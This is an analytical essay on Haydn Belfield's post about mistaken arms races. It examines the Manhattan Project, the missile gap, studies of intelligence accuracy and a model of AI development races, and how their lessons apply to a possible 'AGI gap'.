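# Belfield's "Are you really in a race?": the German bomb, the missile gap and misperceived AI races

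## What the post argues

Haydn Belfield posted *Are you really in a race?*, an essay about mistaken arms races, on the Effective Altruism Forum on 19 May 2022. The forum serves a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them worry about existential risks, meaning events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. According to a biography on a University of Oxford site, Belfield had worked since the start of 2017 at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where he did research and managed academic projects.

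The essay is about the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the American build-up of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) between 1957 and 1962. ICBMs can carry nuclear warheads between the United States and the Soviet Union. Belfield relies mainly on Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and Daniel Ellsberg's memoir *The Doomsday Machine*, and he builds the story around two people, Leo Szilárd and Ellsberg. Szilárd was the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, appealing to him to start work on a bomb. Ellsberg, later a famous whistleblower, was an analyst in the late 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military on nuclear war. Both men spent decades opposing nuclear weapons, but they also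 helped to speed up their development.

Belfield calls a crash programme with very large funding a sprint. His benchmark is peak annual spending of about 0.4% of GDP, which the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme both reached. A race is a contest in which each side speeds up because it believes the other is trying to get there first, so a country can sprint without being in a race. A gap is a lead that people believe a rival holds or is about to gain, as in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s.

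The argument runs as follows:

1. In 1939, and again in 1957, able and well-meaning experts believed that a totalitarian rival was sprinting towards a decisive weapon.
2. Because they believed it, they called for an American sprint and then joined it.
3. The rival was not sprinting. Germany decided against a crash bomb programme in 1942, and the Soviet Union decided against an ICBM build-up in 1958.
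4. The main effect of the American sprints was therefore to bring dangerous weapons forward. Belfield guesses at perhaps ten years for the bomb and about five for ICBMs.
5. AI experts could repeat the mistake over an "AGI gap".

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks. Belfield imagines that sometime in the next few decades, people who work on AI safety and policy come to believe that an unsafe and untrustworthy opponent has more than a 10% chance of building AGI first, so they back a sprint of their own. A sprint costing 0.4% of GDP would have cost the US about $84 billion in 2022. He thinks the most likely version is a project by the US, perhaps with close allies, driven by fear of a Chinese one. If China turned out not to be sprinting, the Americans would have rushed out a dangerous technology before anyone had solved its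 safety problems.

Step 4 is the most speculative part of the history because it depends on what the US would have done without the scare. Belfield says it is "reasonable to assume" that there would have been no sprint without the experts' advocacy, but he does not argue the point at length.

### Trying, sprinting and being close

People who ask "are we in a race?" may mean whether a rival is trying to build the technology at all, whether it is sprinting, or whether it is close, and the answers can differ. One commenter asked whether the US and Germany had been in a nuclear race until 1942, in which case the lesson might be to keep checking that a race is still on. Belfield replied that the level of funding is crucial. Both countries had programmes in those years, but Roosevelt approved serious money only in October 1941. Belfield allowed that there was a race of sorts from 1939 to 1942,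 but "it wasn't a sprint race". In the next comment, someone remarked that sprints presumably start out as jogs. That is a fair worry, because a rival's modest programme this year is weak evidence of what its budget will be in three years' time.

The missile race was misperceived in a different way. The Soviet Union was plainly trying to develop ICBMs, and it tested one successfully in August 1957, fifteen months before the US did. But it was not rushing to build a missile force, and by 1961 American intelligence could find only four deployed Soviet ICBMs.

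The trigger Belfield describes, a 10% chance that the opponent gets there first, is about how close the rival is to winning. The check he recommends is about the rival's effort, since he wants people to be "highly confident" that a rival sprint is under way before they back a sprint of their own. A rival with a small programme could easily have a better than 10% chance of being first if everyone else's programme is small too, while a rival that sprints from far behind could have less. Someone who already finds a 10% chance of losing intolerable will also not want to wait for high confidence. Whether they should wait depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which can't be settled from the two histories alone.

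Even if a rival is racing, that doesn't settle whether racing is a good idea. A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares the situation to cities competing to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can get one. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers, so the other cities' efforts are no reason to want the biggest horse.

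### RAND and the AI risk community

Belfield spends a good part of the essay on what it was like to work at RAND during the missile gap, because he found the description uncomfortably familiar. Ellsberg remembered seventy-hour weeks, lights on all night, and lunches where the analysts talked only about work. They were well paid and argued bluntly. When Ellsberg, the youngest in the room, gave an opinion at an early meeting, the strategist Herman Kahn told him he was absolutely wrong, which made Ellsberg feel at home. The analysts thought they understood the danger better than the generals or the President did. Ellsberg and a colleague, both in their late twenties, turned down RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect.

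Belfield writes that the urgency, the sense of mission and the feeling of secret insight are strikingly similar among people who work on AI risk. He had heard them make the same remarks about not bothering with pensions and being willing to work for free.

It is hard to know how much to make of this likeness. It shows that a group can be clever, sincere and frightened, and still be wrong about its rival. But a community's intensity is not evidence either way about whether its fears are sound. People who faced a real emergency would also work late and skip their pensions, and Belfield does not compare RAND with any group whose alarm proved justified. The secrecy is somewhat different, because it helped to cause the error. Ellsberg later wrote that "my clearances had been my undoing": he and his colleagues were obsessed with a Soviet surprise attack because they could read the secret estimates,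 which were wrong. The comparison with RAND is much closer where AI experts rely on claims about a rival that outsiders cannot check.

### The three lessons

The first lesson is to make sure you are actually in a race. Belfield suggests watching for leading researchers who stop publishing, tracking where computing power is located and who uses it, following government budgets, and using spies as well as open sources. He thinks good information about Germany in 1942 or the Soviet Union in 1957 could have prevented a dangerous escalation.

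The second is to be careful about secrecy. Officials sidelined Army and Navy dissent about the missile gap, and when a 1961 estimate finally showed that the gap did not exist, they classified it above Top Secret. Experts who fear for their clearances have a reason to conform. Belfield also takes from Ellsberg the idea that secrecy is glamorous because it marks those who hold secrets as part of a select group. When a commenter asked whether AI safety organisations should be more open, Belfield answered that he was urging care, above all about secret sprints and about claims of a race based on evidence one is not allowed to see. He does not want everything published, and he welcomed AI developers' growing caution about releasing powerful models.

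The third lesson, that scientists have a lot of power and should not give it up easily, puzzled a commenter named Rohin. He wrote that the atomic scientists seemed to have used their power very effectively, though in the service of a mistaken belief, and asked what not giving it up would look like. Belfield replied that scientists should not join the advocacy for a sprint in the hope of influencing one that is coming anyway, because whether it comes depends partly on them. They also need not stay once they learn that there is no race and that they have no say in the project. Joseph Rotblat, who resigned from the Manhattan Project, was the rare exception who left. In 1949 Oppenheimer, Fermi and other senior physicists strongly opposed building the hydrogen bomb, but they went on working on it after the government overruled them. The only person Ellsberg knew of who quit over the hydrogen bomb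 was his own father, a factory designer, who kept the reason to himself.

This is more definite than the original wording, though a scientist must still judge when influence has run out. The post won one of seven $5,000 second prizes in the 2022 EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, which drew 341 entries. The judges admired its concrete historical example but thought its suggestions were vague and were unsure how well readers already understood them.

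### Do states usually overestimate their rivals?

A commenter named Stefan objected that two cases chosen because they went wrong cannot show how often such things go wrong. He pointed out that Belfield had mentioned examples of the opposite error in passing, but that they seemed to have had no effect on the lessons. He thought it would be better to survey all the relevant cases and see whether people generally overestimate their enemies. Belfield agreed that the post would be "quite clearly" inadequate as evidence of an overall pattern, but said he had not meant it that way. He wanted a machine learning researcher who knows little history to remember the two stories and, at the relevant moment, stop and ask, "wait am I in an Ellsberg situation?"

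Belfield's further examples include a misperception by each side. During the "bomber gap" of 1954 to 1957, US intelligence agencies credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of long-range bombers in their jointly agreed National Intelligence Estimates. The US built its own fleet up to more than 2,500. In 1956 the Soviets had 30 of the M-4 bombers in question, and they made only 93 in total. In the 1970s, Soviet leaders believed that the US was ahead in genetics and would cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, so they cheated on it themselves and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. President Nixon had announced the end of the American programme in 1969.

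By contrast, the Americans underestimated how soon the Soviets would have an atomic bomb. Vince Houghton recounts in War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* that at the end of the Second World War, American intelligence agencies thought 1953 the most likely date. Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, said it would take twenty years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would never manage it. They tested one in August 1949. Belfield also names the British-German battleship race of the early 1900s as a case where the intelligence may have been about right.

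The examples of overestimation are less independent than they look. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) traces the inflated missile estimates to analysts who filled gaps in their knowledge of Soviet industry with American figures, and who had not learned from the bomber gap. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) adds a third American error about the same opponent: in the 1970s the US seriously overestimated what Soviet ICBMs could do. According to *Watching the Bear*, a CIA retrospective on its Soviet analysis, estimators deliberately hedged towards the worst plausible case because an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean "over insurance". They almost never considered that Soviet programmes might be partly a reaction to American ones. This would be an example of the security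 dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival feel less safe and respond in kind. If that was happening, overestimating Soviet forces did considerably more harm than the estimators assumed.

Researchers have tried to count more systematically, at least for nuclear weapons, and their results conflict:

| Study | What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
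| *Misunderestimation* | US estimates of 16 states' nuclear programmes | Overestimates much more common than underestimates or correct estimates |
| Bollfrass | US, British and German estimates of nuclear programmes in the Cold War | US and British estimates right well over 90% of the time; since the 1960s, underestimates ten times as common as overestimates |
| Miller | Close to 200 US judgements of nuclear intentions, 1957–66 | About 80% right, with many false alarms in 1957–58 and few later |

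*Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of a study that Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published in 2014, attributes the errors mainly to policy-related causes. Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher, summarised his own archival work for Good Authority, a political science site. They probably disagree partly because they counted different cases. Most countries never seek the bomb, so analysts who judge that a country will not are usually right. A count that includes many such judgements will show a higher success rate than one limited to states that tried.

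Nicholas Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) offers a partial reconciliation because it looks at change over time. According to its online appendix, US judgments that a country wanted or would want nuclear weapons were right 14 times out of 32 in 1957 and 1958, and 43 times out of 51 from 1960 to 1966. The countries that analysts had wrongly suspected at least twice in the 1950s included Canada, Belgium and Sweden. Miller thinks the agencies learned from their early failures, and he doubts that the new spy satellites explain the change, since they mostly watched other countries. So the missile gap belongs to a period when American intelligence was raising false alarms about nuclear weapons more generally, before its estimates improved.

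The newest evidence concerns individual officials rather than agencies. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman asked 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners to estimate the chances that statements about world affairs were true. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Because the first error is larger, Friedman concludes that officials are especially prone to believe things that are false, which he connects to threat inflation. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence. But these were quick survey answers, and more people work on real estimates. Friedman also cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found the analysts underconfident.

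None of this shows how often the error Belfield describes occurs. The nuclear studies are mostly about whether a country, often a small or friendly one, wanted the bomb at all, while Belfield's concern is whether a great power is funding a crash program to develop a new technology. Stefan's objection therefore stands. But a warning can be worth heeding even if we don't know how often the error occurs, as long as the error is possible and the harm it would do far outweighs the effort of checking for it.

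### The Bulletin article

In an early comment on the post, Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on giving, objected that Belfield had neglected what would have happened if the fears had been right. The two later made the case more carefully in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2022. They grant that not all sprints are mistaken, and that not all mistaken sprints are dangerous or even "suboptimal". They take the term from the political scientist Charles Glaser, who calls arming suboptimal when a state's build-up poorly matches its security environment.

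The distinction is between a false belief and a bad decision. Belfield and Ruhl say that the atomic scientists were "surely right" to push for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany, even though Germany was not sprinting to build one. Belfield had said much the same in the original post, though the point is easy to miss among the regrets.

Belfield and Ruhl also see reason to expect more trouble with AI than with missiles, because software is harder to verify than traditional military hardware. They cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that a country could fairly easily fake an advance in AI and lead its rivals to spend heavily pursuing something that may not be achievable.

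## The German bomb and the missile gap: what was feared and what was there

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split the uranium nucleus. Within months physicists in several countries realised that a chain of these splittings, or fissions, might power a bomb. Some of those in Britain and America were refugees who knew how good their former colleagues in Germany were. The Allies later had other reasons to worry. According to HistoryNet, they knew that German physicists had begun work on uranium two years before the Americans. They also saw the Germans quickly repair a Norwegian plant that Allied raids had damaged. The plant made heavy water, which some reactors need.

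In August 1939, Einstein and Szilárd asked Roosevelt to appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, to secure a supply of uranium ore and to help speed up experiments. This was less than the Manhattan Project that Belfield's timeline in *Are you really in a race?* has them advocating. They also warned Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. He set up a small committee, which had $6,000 to spend in its first year.

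Roosevelt changed his mind in 1941 largely because of British research. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a bomb would need surprisingly little uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions easily. A British government committee, code-named MAUD, concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible and could be ready in time to affect the war. Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's wartime research, described the British findings on 9 October to Roosevelt, who gave his approval that day. So Einstein's letter to Roosevelt gets too much of the credit, or blame. But Frisch and Peierls also feared a German bomb, which fits Belfield's wider claim that frightened experts started the programme.

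### What Germany decided, and who decided it

Germany had a nuclear weapons programme. The historian Mark Walker shows in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* that its scientists understood what they were working towards. In 1939 two physical chemists in Hamburg wrote to the army about nuclear explosives, and the Army Ordnance Office, which developed weapons, spread the research among several institutes. By the end of 1941 the scientists had established that a reactor could in principle produce both energy and material for a bomb. British and American scientists reached the same conclusion at almost exactly the same time.

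Army Ordnance then received a 150-page report, probably by its own nuclear expert Kurt Diebner and some younger scientists, which strongly recommended moving to an industrial scale. The war in Russia was going badly, other weapons needed the same resources, and some critical materials were scarce, so Army Ordnance rejected the recommendation and nobody reopened the decision.

Belfield's timeline reads "June 1942: Hitler decides against an atomic program for practical reasons", and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article repeats the claim. But Walker points out that Army Ordnance made the decision alone, more than half a year before the scientists met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, in June 1942. The mistake goes back to Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist on the project, who after the war attributed the decision to the meeting with Speer. Heisenberg had played a large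 part in that meeting and, Walker thinks, preferred not to be associated with the army.

Two of Belfield's three reasons still hold after the correction: a bomb would come too late, and Germany could not spare the materials and manpower. The third, that Heisenberg could not rule out fission igniting the atmosphere, comes from Speer's recollections of 1942, so it can hardly explain a decision the army had already made.

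The earlier date partly supports Belfield's argument. Full-scale work on the Manhattan Project began only in late 1942, so nearly all of the expensive part took place after Germany had dropped out. But from 1939 through most of 1941, when the experts were making their case, Germany had not yet decided whether to pursue a crash programme, so even a perfectly placed spy could not have told Roosevelt in October 1941 that it had decided against one.

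Another historian, Alex Wellerstein (2016), in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen*, thinks the American decision is the one that needs explaining. Given what anyone knew in 1941, it was a bold prediction that a bomb could be ready during the war. The Germans thought the attempt was not worth the risk and expense. This was not simply ignorance, since Army Ordnance correctly estimated in 1942 that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of uranium-235. Historians still disagree about why Germany failed, but one reason Wellerstein gives is that the Germans did not fear an Allied bomb the way the Allies feared a German one.

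### When the Allies found out

According to Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), British intelligence knew by the summer of 1942 that the German effort was still experimental, and did not tell the Americans. A Norwegian at the heavy water plant provided part of the evidence, reporting that it shipped to only two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig, rather than to one large site. Paul Rosbaud, a British spy in Germany, is supposed to have reported the decision itself.

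The claim about Rosbaud rests mainly on a 1986 book by Arnold Kramish. A 2008 conference abstract, *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, calls Kramish's revelations "understandably, thinly documented". The heavy water evidence is suggestive, but a programme in its first year might also send its supplies to a couple of laboratories. Some people in Britain probably had good reason to doubt the German threat in 1942, but that doesn't mean the Allies knew there was none.

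The American record is clearer. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, describes how American scientists first tried to gather intelligence through their own contacts in Europe but got little they could use. In the summer of 1943 the government gave Leslie Groves, the project's director, control of all atomic intelligence. Groves sent a mission called Alsos to follow the Allied armies and seize German scientists and papers. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found a large collection of papers at the University of Strasbourg in November 1944. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one "in a reasonable time". Preston (2017), in a student thesis at Columbia University, argues that the Allies remained unsure until shortly before the surrender. The two dates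 are only months apart, and both are at least two years after the British reports.

Even good information might not have dispelled the fear of a German bomb. Heisenberg visited the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in 1941, and nobody knows exactly what they said. Wellerstein thinks that even if Heisenberg had told Bohr flatly that Germany was not building a bomb, few people would have believed it without concrete proof.

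Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left at the end of 1944. In a 1985 account, he gave two reasons. The first was that the war in Europe looked likely to end before the bomb was ready, and if it took the Americans so long, "then my fear of the Germans being first was groundless." The second was that, towards the end of the year, it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their project, and "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". According to Ellsberg, officials threatened Rotblat with deportation to stop him telling colleagues why he was leaving.

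Pablo, a commenter on Belfield's post, pointed out that Rotblat had no special information. Everyone at Los Alamos could have drawn the same conclusion, and many had joined because of the Germans, yet almost nobody left. Pablo took this as a separate warning that people who have invested heavily in a project are less likely to abandon it when the evidence turns against its purpose. Rotblat's case supports this, because anyone who knew the project's schedule and read the war news could have worked out the first of the two reasons without intelligence reports.

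Wellerstein describes how officials gradually came to see the bomb as a weapon the US would use first, against Japan, rather than as a deterrent against Germany. In July 1945, two months after the German surrender, Szilárd and about seventy other scientists petitioned President Truman to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender and he personally decided on it. They recalled that the bomb's original purpose had been defence against Germany. The petition did not reach Truman. Wellerstein says that the goal of the project had changed, though the petition can look like a change of heart by the scientists.

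Secrecy helped Groves keep scientists out of decisions about how to use the bomb, and it kept Rotblat's reasons from spreading. But according to Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, its main purpose was to stop the Germans finding out about the Allied effort. If they had found out, they might have reconsidered their own. Belfield does not consider this possibility, and it makes the German case harder to use in an argument against secrecy.

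### Ten years earlier?

Belfield supports his guess of ten years for the bomb by arguing that the US would have struggled to justify spending on that scale in peacetime, and that the Soviet Union caught up in four years only because its spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project.

The project's speed supports him. It is still the fastest that anyone has gone from deciding to build a nuclear weapon to having one, according to Wellerstein, and a few months' delay would have meant no bombs were ready before the war ended. Later programmes had an easier start. After Nagasaki everyone knew that a bomb would work, and the Americans immediately published a general account of how they had built it, which the Soviets translated. Even so, Britain took from 1947 to 1952 to get from a decision to a test, although it had taken part in the Manhattan Project. It is therefore quite believable that a first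 bomb built without any of this help would have come in the mid-1950s.

The British role is the main reason for doubt. Britain had its own project and a favourable report in 1941, so American scientists could not have prevented a bomb just by keeping quiet. Britain could not easily have afforded a large programme during the war, but it might have started one straight afterwards, and that might have prompted the Americans to do the same. I think a decade is in the upper part of a wide range.

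The length of the delay matters to Belfield because he thinks international control of nuclear weapons would have had much better prospects if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in March 1953. With a five-year delay, it would still have arrived while Stalin was alive.

### How the analysts arrived at hundreds of missiles

The missile scare built up over a few months. The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test on 26 August 1957, launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October, and sent up a dog, Laika, on 3 November. In the Gaither Report, delivered on 7 November, a committee first chaired by Rowan Gaither, who had helped found RAND, warned President Eisenhower that the Soviets could soon have a dangerous lead in missiles. The committee urged him to raise the planned American force from 80 ICBMs to 600. By the summer of 1958, Ellsberg recalled, the Air Force and the CIA expected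 several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade.

The US government has since released many of the National Intelligence Estimates. The table gives the intelligence agencies' joint best estimates of the number of Soviet ICBM launchers, or of missiles on launchers.

| Middle of | February 1960 estimate | June 1961 estimate | September 1961 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
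| 1960 | 35 | – | – |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 50–100 | 10–25 (as of September) |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 100–200 | no substantial increase yet |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 150–300 | 75–125 |

The September figures are the closest of the three to what was there, though the one for 1963 was still a forecast.

These documents don't quite fit the story of a mistaken belief in a Soviet sprint. In *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), the agencies calculated that 400 to 500 missiles ready to fire by mid-1961 would severely threaten American bomber bases. The Soviets could reach that number only through a crash programme, they wrote, and there was "no indication that such a Soviet effort is now underway." In June 1961 they still described the Soviet pace as deliberate rather than extremely urgent. By 1960, then, most of the agencies correctly judged that the Soviets were not sprinting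 but still expected far too many missiles. Only the Air Force dissented from the judgement that the Soviets would settle for less than "decisive military superiority".

The estimators had almost no direct evidence. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* records that in August 1960 they could not identify a single operational launch site outside the test range. They based their numbers partly on what they thought the Soviets would want missiles for, on Soviet production habits and on their own "sense of the tempo" of the programme. In an annex, the CIA (1961) contrasted this with its bomber estimates, which rested mainly on good information about production and units.

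In an August 1960 dissent, the Army's intelligence chief identified the error. Analysts had looked for signs of deployment and found none, and this was much of the direct evidence. He argued that the agencies had set it aside as insufficient and were thereby led into "unrealistic over-estimation". The Air Force's intelligence chief, by contrast, believed in June 1961 that there were at least 120 launchers, partly because of extreme Soviet secrecy and the large areas that nobody had been able to examine.

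*Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) shows how far apart the American estimates were in 1960. The Army and Navy expected the Soviets to have 50 missiles on launchers in mid-1961, while the CIA expected 150 and the Air Force 200. The Air Force, which would operate America's own ICBMs, had the most to gain from a high estimate, and the Army and Navy were competing with it for money. All three services may have been influenced by their interests, but the Army and Navy were closer to the truth. Their view did not prevail, as Belfield says, but it appeared in the estimates, where every reader could see it.

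### The correction of 1961

Belfield dates the discovery that the Soviets had only four ICBMs to an estimate of 7 June 1961. But that estimate, which the CIA has released as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), still put the number of launchers at 50 to 100, though the Army and Navy thought there were no more than a few. The "sharp downward revision" came on 21 September, in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

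Censors have removed the lines that name the new sources, but the most important was the Corona satellite, which first returned film from orbit in August 1960. Analysts learned from photographs of the test range what a launch site looked like, and they made their first positive identifications of deployment sites. By September 1961 they believed they had good coverage of more than half of the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be, so the absence of missiles in the photographs was now real evidence. Many areas they had suspected turned out to contain none. John D. Gresham, writing for Warfare History Network, adds that the estimate drew on material from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West.

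Ellsberg's "exactly four" is more precise than the estimate of 10 to 25 launchers. But the analysts said the Soviets might be able to fire only a token salvo from a few launchers at the test range and one other site, "perhaps Plesetsk", where Ellsberg places the four. His figure of about forty American missiles is roughly right for that autumn, although they would all have been Atlas missiles, because the first Titan squadron became operational only in April 1962. The Air Force still put the number of Soviet launchers at about 50.

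In the September estimate, the analysts also inferred that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were cumbersome, and to press on with a better model. The analysts still thought the Soviets eventually wanted several hundred ICBMs. Meanwhile, the Soviets had been building shorter-range missiles quickly. They had some 250 to 300 launchers for these, mostly within range of Europe, so West Germans and Turks had good reason to feel threatened by Soviet missiles in 1961.

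On 21 October, a month after the revision, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric gave a speech, influenced by Ellsberg, signalling that the Americans knew there was no gap. The government thus revealed the estimate's main conclusion while keeping the estimate itself secret. Secrecy probably did more harm before then, when outsiders could not check the alarming numbers.

Belfield thinks the speech may itself have done damage. Khrushchev had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Germany, and Soviet leaders took the speech as a deliberate humiliation in reply. On 30 October the Soviet Union tested the largest bomb ever exploded. Belfield calls the test part of the immediate response to the speech, but it can't have been, because Khrushchev had announced it on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke. It is harder to say whether the humiliation contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a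 year later.

### Five years earlier?

Belfield's estimate of five years for ICBMs is weaker than the one for the bomb. Eisenhower gave the ICBM programme the highest national priority in September 1955, two years before Sputnik. The first American test, which failed, was in June 1957, before the Soviet success and before the Gaither committee had reported. Fear of Soviet rockets also influenced the 1955 decision, so Belfield could reply that the scare began earlier, but that would mean the Gaither Report and the missile gap did not start the sprint.

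The scare is more likely to have affected how many missiles the Americans built, and how fast. Belfield bases his five years on when the Soviets began their own build-up, which assumes that the Americans would otherwise have waited for them. I see no strong reason to think so. In the September 1961 estimate, analysts expected Soviet numbers to start rising significantly after the second half of 1962, and American planners would have wanted to be ready.

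The US went on to build about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a newer, solid-fuel type. Gresham says the head of Strategic Air Command had pressed for 10,000. Most of the 1,000 came after the September revision, so a false belief about Soviet numbers can't fully explain them.

### After the belief had gone

According to Belfield, Einstein and Ellsberg called their involvement the greatest mistake of their lives, and the Bulletin article says the same of Szilárd. The description fits Einstein best. Einstein, who did not work on the Manhattan Project, told the chemist Linus Pauling in 1954 that signing the letter to Roosevelt had been the one great mistake of his life, but that the danger of a German bomb gave some justification. Ellsberg wrote that he and his colleagues "made our country and the world less safe", and called this inexcusable, but the passages Belfield quotes do not rank it among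 his mistakes. From Szilárd, Belfield quotes only a remark to Enrico Fermi after the first chain reaction, in December 1942, that it would go down as a black day in human history. The remark expresses foreboding rather than regret, and Szilárd stayed on the project for the rest of the war.

In both cases the programme continued after the belief that had justified it had ended. Belfield told Pablo that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one. One of his examples was the Soviet biological weapons programme. It had created a large group of officials, officers and industries with a stake in its growth, and Brezhnev expanded it.

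The Soviets eventually built the large ICBM force that the Americans had feared, but by then the analysts had gone from overestimating Soviet missile forces to underestimating them. In its history *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, the CIA acknowledges that its 1960s forecasts failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments.

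## What it is worth to know whether a rival is sprinting

In a comment on *Are you really in a race?*, Christian Ruhl suspected some hindsight bias, since Belfield knows how both stories ended and the people who called for the American sprints did not. Ruhl argued that if nobody can be sure what an adversary intends or can do, scepticism is not obviously the right response, and it is better to weigh the possible outcomes. One possible outcome during the war was that a murderous totalitarian regime would get the bomb first and permanently dominate its region, or even become a global superpower. Given that risk, Ruhl thought the Americans had been right to sprint.

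Belfield mostly agreed, telling Ruhl that what the experts did in 1939–42 and around 1957–59 was defensible. But he added that accurate information would have been useful in those years, and that when it arrived, in 1944 and 1961, it did not stop the build-up. Another commenter then asked whether Einstein's letter was a tragedy, as Belfield's subtitle calls it, or whether the tragedy was carrying on after the German programme had shut down. The second description is better if the early decision was sound.

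### An illustrative calculation

A made-up example illustrates what it could be worth to check whether a rival is sprinting. Let p be the chance that it is. If the rival sprints and you don't, you lose L = 30. Sprinting prevents that loss but always does harm A = 6, because it brings a dangerous technology forward. The expected loss is A if you sprint and pL if you don't, so sprinting is better if p is above A/L = 0.2.

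| Chance of a rival sprint (p) | Expected loss if you sprint | Expected loss if you do not | Expected loss with a perfect check first | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 6 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 27 | 5.4 | 0.6 |

At p = 0.5, Ruhl is right that sprinting is the better choice if you have to decide without knowing whether your rival is sprinting. But a perfect check would halve the expected loss, because you would sprint only when you needed to. The check is worth 3, minus the expected loss from delay. If waiting for the answer raises a sprinting rival's chance of beating you by 20 percentage points, the delay cancels the whole benefit.

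At p = 0.1 it is better not to sprint. Belfield's trigger is also 10%, but it refers to the chance that the opponent gets to AGI first, not the chance that it is sprinting. The answer depends heavily on L and A. Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be twenty times as bad as the harm from their own sprint should sprint whenever p is above 5%. Someone who thinks the main danger is that anybody builds AGI before solving its safety problems will put A close to L and will hardly ever want to sprint. If a sprint has only a 50% chance of preventing the loss, the threshold doubles to 0.4.

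Real checks are imperfect. Suppose a check never raises a false alarm but misses some sprints. At p = 0.5, a check that catches 80% of real sprints is worth only 0.6. One that catches 75% or fewer is worth nothing, because even if it found no sign of a sprint, you would still put the chance of one at 0.2 or more and have no reason to hold back. Information is also worth nothing to a government that will carry on whatever it learns, so the second half of Belfield's reply matters as much as the first.

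The calculation considers only two options. Fredrik Lundberg, commenting on Belfield and Ruhl's article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed out that the Allies could also sabotage the German work, as they did in Norway, or win the war before Germany finished a bomb.

### When your sprint changes what the rival does

So far, your actions have not affected p. In a security dilemma they do, because if a rival sees you sprint in response to a suspected race, it may start one. Suppose the rival is certain to sprint if you do, unless it is already sprinting, and that two simultaneous sprints do 10 more units of harm because both sides cut corners. The harm from sprinting is then 16 units, and the threshold rises from 0.2 to about 0.53, so sprinting is no longer worthwhile at p = 0.5.

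Such a mistake is hard to recognise afterwards. Once the rival has responded with its own sprint, spies will find it, and the original fear will look justified. Even talk may be enough to start a sprint. One commenter on Belfield's post said that Japan supposedly began its biological weapons programme because Westerners were writing about the dangers of germ warfare and the need to ban it, which the Japanese took as a sign that Western programmes existed.

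### When it is dangerous to know more

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) found that better information can make a race more dangerous. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety is highest wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams may also feel enmity towards each other, and at the highest level of enmity, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

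For two teams with the highest enmity and a maximum capability of 2, the model's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows anything about either team's capability, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When the capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the other team is close behind, which happens more often. With less enmity, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, but total ignorance is never more dangerous than either.

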